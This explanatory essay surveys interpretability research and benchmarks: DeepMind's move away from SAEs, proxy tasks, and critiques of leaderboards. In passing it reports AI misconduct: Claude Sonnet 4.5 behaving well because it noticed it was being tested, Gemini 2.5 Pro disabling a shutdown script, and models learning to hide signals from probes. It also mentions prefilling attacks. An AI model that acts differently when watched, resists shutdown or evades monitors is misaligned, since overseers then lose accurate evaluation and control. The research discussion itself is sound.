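Google DeepMind provides the best-documented case of test results changing what interpretability researchers work on. Its interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then announced in 2025 that it would deprioritize research on improving them. Smith and colleagues explain the decision in the same post where they report that SAE probes did badly at detecting harmful intent.

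They found their own experiment disheartening, but say it alone wouldn't have made them change course. They also cite negative results from Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on removing dangerous knowledge, and Wu and colleagues on steering, which must be AxBench. Any one of these could have been an unlucky choice of task. But if SAEs were a big step forward, they argue, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simple methods. The few clear successes they knew of mostly involved concepts that are easy for an SAE to capture, such as whether a piece of text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). They suspected that the field had over-invested in SAEs.

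AxBench was one of several stated reasons for the decision. A ranking of SAE designs couldn't have led to that decision, because some SAE always comes first. The team had to compare SAEs with other kinds of methods to learn that they might not be worth the effort.

### What a proxy task is

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would instead work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress by proxy tasks.

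A researcher starts with a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe. People usually can't test it directly because it concerns future models. The proxy task is a related problem that they can test on today's models. These are some of the team's examples:

| North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|
| Stop models from acting differently when someone tests them | Suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it |
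| Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Give a model a known goal and see whether investigators who haven't been told can find it |
| Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies in natural settings, such as when a model has faked a test and someone asks about it |
| Control what a model learns when nobody can remove a misleading cue from the data | Put the cue in every training example and stop the model from learning it, without changing the data |

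Researchers choose a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. Reconstruction error fails this test. The team's new SAE designs had lowered it, but nobody could say what a given error meant for what an SAE can do. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, from Kantamneni's group, also warns that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. DeepMind's researchers learned more from predicting that SAE probes would cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because that prediction was mostly wrong.

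A proxy task can also test understanding. If a researcher thinks a model refuses harmful requests because of a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model comply. The team wants such predictions to be stated without interpretability terms. "Steering with this vector increases blackmail" is better evidence than "this latent seems to represent awareness of being tested", because people can check the first claim without trusting the method.

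### The Sonnet 4.5 example

DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from one pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although one hope for them was that they would find cleaner directions for concepts like this one.

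This was useful for safety and didn't require anyone to understand much about how Sonnet works. But the result is harder to interpret than a benchmark score. The vector might contain something that makes the model misbehave, in which case part of the 8% would come from the intervention. DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but agrees that researchers have to check for it. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone.

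If this became a leaderboard that ranked vectors by how much misalignment they reveal, the winner would probably be a vector that causes misalignment. DeepMind's team similarly says that researchers should optimise for suppressing test awareness and not for the misalignment rate, so that the rate remains a fair measurement.

In another example, the team did not use the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown came first, it always complied, so they investigated no further. They recommend using complicated methods only when simple ones fail. If black-box methods usually work, as they did in AuditBench,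 this policy will lead interpretability researchers to spend less time studying model internals.

### What commenters objected

One commenter argued that people can rarely predict how a major discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. In this view, asking researchers for a plan that produces useful results within ten years would discourage them from doing the most important work. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from the modest, practical work the first had criticised.

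*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case using the history of glass. Around 1600, Venetian glassmakers made spectacles, which were extremely useful. Galileo made lenses from the same glass, pointed them at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions of his day and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and changed the text. The corrected story is closer to DeepMind's position, which also allows curiosity where something important is likely to turn up.

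DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much of it the field should do, but they think researchers already do too much because they enjoy it. They suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then looking for a proxy task that confirms the insight. Lindsey's team works more loosely, using objective tasks to check a result at the end but not to guide the research. One of its projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and continued for a month or two without a clear goal before the team found anything it could test.

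A more technical objection concerns which models to use. DeepMind's team prefers to study real problems in current models rather than model organisms, whose quirks may not carry over. A commenter replied that current models can be misleading too. Prefilling the start of a model's answer gets secrets out of today's models because they don't detect it, but smarter models probably will. Researchers could test this now by teaching a model organism about prefilling attacks and seeing which tools still work. Prefilling was one of the best tools in AuditBench, but the ranking might reverse on a model that could detect it. DeepMind's side accepted model organisms for narrow tests like this, but doubted that people who simply explore one will discover anything general.

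The team also warns that its own method is subject to Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise it. A lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a proxy task and miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, describes this as the main risk of the approach. The team proposes to keep testing on new data and to replace a proxy task when it stops tracking the North Star. Replacing a task is harder on a public leaderboard, because old scores can't be compared with new ones.

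### Did benchmarks change the tools people use?

In December 2025, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large new collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. The release is consistent with DeepMind's earlier decision to give SAEs lower priority, which was about inventing better SAEs, not using them. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say in *Gemma Scope 2* that they made the collection in response to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study model behaviour, and that they are less excited about research into new SAE designs.

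The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs use Matryoshka training, the nested design that did best on most of SAEBench. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, one reason for this choice is that the method is known to reduce feature absorption. Google DeepMind (2025) says in its official announcement that the method helps SAEs detect more useful concepts. Neither explanation mentions SAEBench, but much of the evidence came from benchmark-style tests. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann and Nabeshima (2025) report less absorption and better results on sparse probing and concept erasure, with slightly worse reconstruction. In a discussion of *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a parallel project, another developer confirmed that the design "dramatically" improved SAEBench's absorption score on Gemma-2-2B.

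The absorption metric is probably the best example of a benchmark metric working as its designers hoped. Researchers identified a specific flaw in SAEs and found a way to measure it. Others then reduced the flaw, and the improved design reached everyone who downloads the collection. It helps that people can check the score by looking for absorption in individual latents.

The old curve of reconstruction against L0 still influenced the rest of the design. McDougall and colleagues mostly use JumpReLU, which gives each latent a threshold it must pass to become active. They chose it because it does slightly better on that curve and lets them easily penalise latents that are active too often. They mainly evaluate reconstruction, L0, the effect on the language model's predictions, how often latents are active, and automated interpretability. They explain that there is no consensus on how to measure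 SAE quality reliably.

The change in research papers is clearer. New SAE designs now usually come with SAEBench scores, new steering methods with AxBench scores and new circuit methods with MIB scores. Prompting has become a standard baseline for steering. These papers show that benchmarks changed what researchers report, but it's harder to show that they changed what researchers choose to study. For example, Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu led AxBench, in which SAEs did badly, and later published *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which argues for using neurons. The AxBench result may have led to the later paper, but the order of publication doesn't establish that, and the later paper's abstract gives a different motivation, that some neurons are interpretable after all.

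### The case for shared scores

Supporters of benchmarks can point to how quickly researchers changed their minds about SAEs. They had shown one another impressive latents for well over a year, but once they compared SAEs with probes and prompts on the same data, a leading team reconsidered within months. Without strong baselines to beat, Kantamneni's group could easily have stopped at its early, promising results.

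Shared scores should also help small improvements add up, because each team can see what the last one achieved and build on it. Steering is the best example. RePS kept the single vector that earlier methods used, so researchers could credit its higher AxBench score to the better training objective. The argument is weaker for SAE designs, where many reported gains are too small to distinguish from noise, so even a series of them may not add up to a real improvement.

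### The case against them

The first complaint, which Peng and colleagues make in defence of SAEs, is that a benchmark needs correct answers, so people test what they already know how to label. An auditing game partly avoids the problem because the investigator doesn't know the answer, but the person who built the game does. So none of these tests can include a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has imagined.

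Critics also say that scores favour control over explanation. Researchers can measure in an afternoon whether an intervention worked, but finding out whether an explanation was right may take years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes understanding and intervention as two scoreboards and argues that the second "eats" the first when a field tries to keep both. In steering, for example, FLAS reached the top of AxBench with a large network that is much harder to understand than a single direction. A commenter on DeepMind's post asked why Anthropic didn't steer Sonnet to believe it was always being tested. That might have kept the measured rate of misalignment at zero for every user, but nobody would have learned why the model behaves differently when it thinks no one is checking.

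The evidence only partly fits this complaint. Heyman and Vandeputte also wanted a higher AxBench score, and competing for it led them to study what prompts do inside the model. They did this because they asked why the best method was winning, which the scoring didn't require.

The third complaint is that researchers tune their methods to the benchmark. MAttr, for example, trains on nearly the same quantity that MIB's leaderboard measures. There is little sign of dishonesty in this. Optimising the stated objective is normal practice in machine learning, and it works well when that objective is what researchers want.

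*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda, proposes judging explanations by whether experts can use them to find a model's errors and whether automated tools can then fix those errors. This test is closer to what people want, since a plausible explanation that nobody could use would fail. It would still favour control, because a correct explanation could also fail if it offered no way to change the model.

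### The ambitious reply

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, answered DeepMind within days. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that the field should still try to understand networks completely, partly because a full explanation can settle questions that outside tests can't, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao compares it to debugging software, where a programmer can add print statements and learn a little from each run, or use a debugger and see at once that several assumptions were wrong.

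The other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's. A method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. If researchers know why a method works, they have a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. On this view, a method's success on a current safety task is weak evidence that it will work on the systems people are most worried about.

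Gao doesn't reject measurement, and says ambitious work has surprisingly good feedback. To test explanations of features, researchers can replace the model's activations with the values the explanations predict, then check whether the model still works. To test a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

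If a paper explains the same behaviour as an earlier one but passes a stricter test, its result will look no more impressive, and may look worse, so researchers have little incentive to write it. Gao thinks the field has to solve this socially, by giving more credit for rigour. This weak incentive may be the most serious way that benchmarks hold back understanding, because a leaderboard fixes one level of strictness, and a team that adopts a harder standard gets no credit on it.

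As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. The 2022 circuit for the "Alice and Bob" task had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and didn't explain the MLP layers at all. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It also used a slightly stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over general text instead of averages over prompts for the same task. However, the team trained new models specifically to have simple circuits, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Gao expects people can extend the method to existing models, but that is a guess.

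One commenter questioned whether the goal makes sense, because AI systems contain more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. A person might look up only the details needed for one question, but would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that changes the answer. If the goal is only to be more reliable than simpler methods, the commenter asked, how does it differ from pragmatic interpretability?

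Another commenter gave a perhaps better argument for ambition. Suppose developers use a probe to detect bad behaviour and then train the model until the probe stops detecting any. The model may learn to hide the signal instead of behaving well. This limits how useful any simple detector can be, however well it scores today. Someone who understood where the behaviour came from could correct the cause, and might be harder to fool. No current benchmark tests this directly, because none uses models trained against the tools. The same commenter called the existing ambitious projects promising only in the sense that they could lead somewhere after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

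Both camps therefore want measurements for interpretability, but they disagree about what to measure. DeepMind's team wants to judge even ambitious work by its results on tasks, while Gao would judge it by how completely it explains the model. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, DeepMind's choice looks better, because a complete explanation would be useless if it came too late. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead. Gao grants that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the possible benefit justifies the bet.

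*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) tries to combine the two by training an AI assistant to understand a model. The assistant gets a task that should require knowledge of the model's internals, such as predicting the model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a second part must answer questions using only that list, which people can also read. The hope is that the assistant will understand the whole model while people ask it practical questions.

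This turns the benchmark into the training objective, so any mismatch between the task and real understanding becomes more dangerous. Natural language autoencoders, which learn in a similar way, already show this problem. Bazzani and Mossing found that training them longer can make them less useful to an auditor. To address this, the proposal would reward assistants for making claims that people can test, or for how well a person does with their help. That would bring the objective closer to the goal, but the training data would be far more expensive.

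### Are neurons already interpretable?

A dispute from November 2026 shows how much findings can depend on the choice of test. SAEs became popular because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. Goodfire, an interpretability company, now argues that neurons in transformers are easier to interpret than people assumed, or even "already clean".

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises the company's evidence. Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. It sorted the occasions on which each neuron is active by context and by the reason for the activity, and found that most neurons had just one such group. It also produced automated descriptions that predict when neurons will be active.

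*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds that circuits built from MLP neurons need no more units than circuits built from SAE latents. Earlier work had reported that SAE circuits needed fewer. If the new result holds up, researchers can trace many circuits without training an SAE.

Neither result contradicts the old examples of messy neurons. A neuron that responds to both Korean text and citations will look messy to someone who searches the whole internet for text that activates it. In a circuit for English grammar, the same neuron may do only one thing, because none of the prompts contain Korean or citations. The circuit will then be small and easy to explain, and the explanation will be right for those prompts.

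testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but asks which texts it used. People want interpretability mainly for situations where a model does something new and unexpected, so an explanation that works on familiar text may fail when they need it. The post suggests testing on jailbreaks, random gibberish, system prompts, and rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour. Another suggestion is to invent a random environment with its own rules, show the model a list of observations from it, and study how the model predicts the next one. The post also sets a standard for success, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

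These are proposals rather than results, so the reply doesn't show that Goodfire is wrong. But *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the choice of texts matters so much. Its hypothetical example is a neuron that makes a translation model write "el doctor", the masculine form, in Spanish. In the training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A researcher can describe the neuron as detecting doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or as detecting men, which would not. Both descriptions predict the neuron's activity perfectly on this data. Only a new kind of sentence, such as one about a female doctor or a male nurse, can show which is right.

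Lee and colleagues want explanations to make falsifiable claims and to hold up on unfamiliar inputs, because neither more data of the same kind nor a more precise score would help. A benchmark could enforce this by using one set of texts to write explanations and a very different set to test them. Kantamneni's English-only "living room" latent would have failed such a test.

### What research on other benchmarks can teach this field

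Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are broken but can be fixed. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples of their influence on research. In 1987, a US defence agency's first benchmark for converting speech to text showed that the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods. The result helped bring on an "AI winter", and by the magazine's account interest and funding stayed low for 25 years. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet by a wide margin, and the field revived.

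The first example should worry anyone who wants benchmarks to end weak ideas quickly. The test may have been right about the systems of 1987, but it gave no evidence about the network that won in 2012. Similarly, AxBench provides good evidence that people shouldn't use today's SAEs to steer a model towards an arbitrary concept, but little evidence about whether unsupervised methods will ever explain a model.

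Hardt has also studied why benchmarks drive progress despite their faults. One reason is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are inaccurate. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their order hardly changed, so a researcher who had picked the best model on the old test would still have picked a good one.

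A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose a method's score is its true quality $q$ plus a bias $b$ from the test and some random noise $e$. The difference between two methods is then

$$s_1 - s_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + (b_1 - b_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

If the test inflates both methods' scores equally, their ranking stays the same. That is roughly what happened with ImageNet, where the old photographs were easier for every model.

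In interpretability, benchmark biases often affect methods differently. AxBench favours methods that learn from the same language model that judges them. SAEBench's test for removing biased information can favour SAEs that spread a concept over many latents. MIB's CPR favours circuits that overshoot. So the reassuring result about rankings applies only when the methods are similar and the test's biases affect them equally. It probably holds for two steering vectors trained on the same data, but not for a vector and a prompt.

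Research on leaderboard gaming applies better to interpretability benchmarks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks chat models by users' votes. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4. Companies could test variants this way and publish only the best result. Even if all the variants are equally good, the best of 27 will score about two standard deviations above their average by chance.

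This can happen even in a small field, because one team can do it alone. If researchers train ten equally good SAEs and report the best score, they gain about 1.54 standard deviations. On SAEBench's TPP with 50 latents removed, that gain is 0.032 from test noise alone, which is a third of a typical score. The researchers may not intend to cheat, since trying ten settings and keeping the best is an ordinary way to develop a method. Scoring the chosen SAE again with new random seeds would remove most of this advantage.

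MIB has a hidden test set, the usual protection against gaming. It stops entrants from memorising the answers, but it doesn't help if the scoring formula is flawed, because a circuit that overshoots on public prompts will overshoot on hidden ones too. This limitation hardly matters in image recognition, where everyone agrees that a photograph of a dog should be labelled "dog".

The number of researchers also matters. ImageNet's leaderboard has hundreds of entries, so a lucky result soon faces competition, and many outsiders have a reason to look for mistakes. Wiblin estimates that mechanistic interpretability has hundreds of researchers in total, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the pragmatic kind had the equivalent of 30 to 60 working full-time. MIB's competition drew four teams, some of which shared members with each other and with the organisers.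 With so few entrants, a high rank partly reflects who took part, because a method nobody entered might have won. A flaw in the scoring can also last for years if only the people who designed it are likely to notice.
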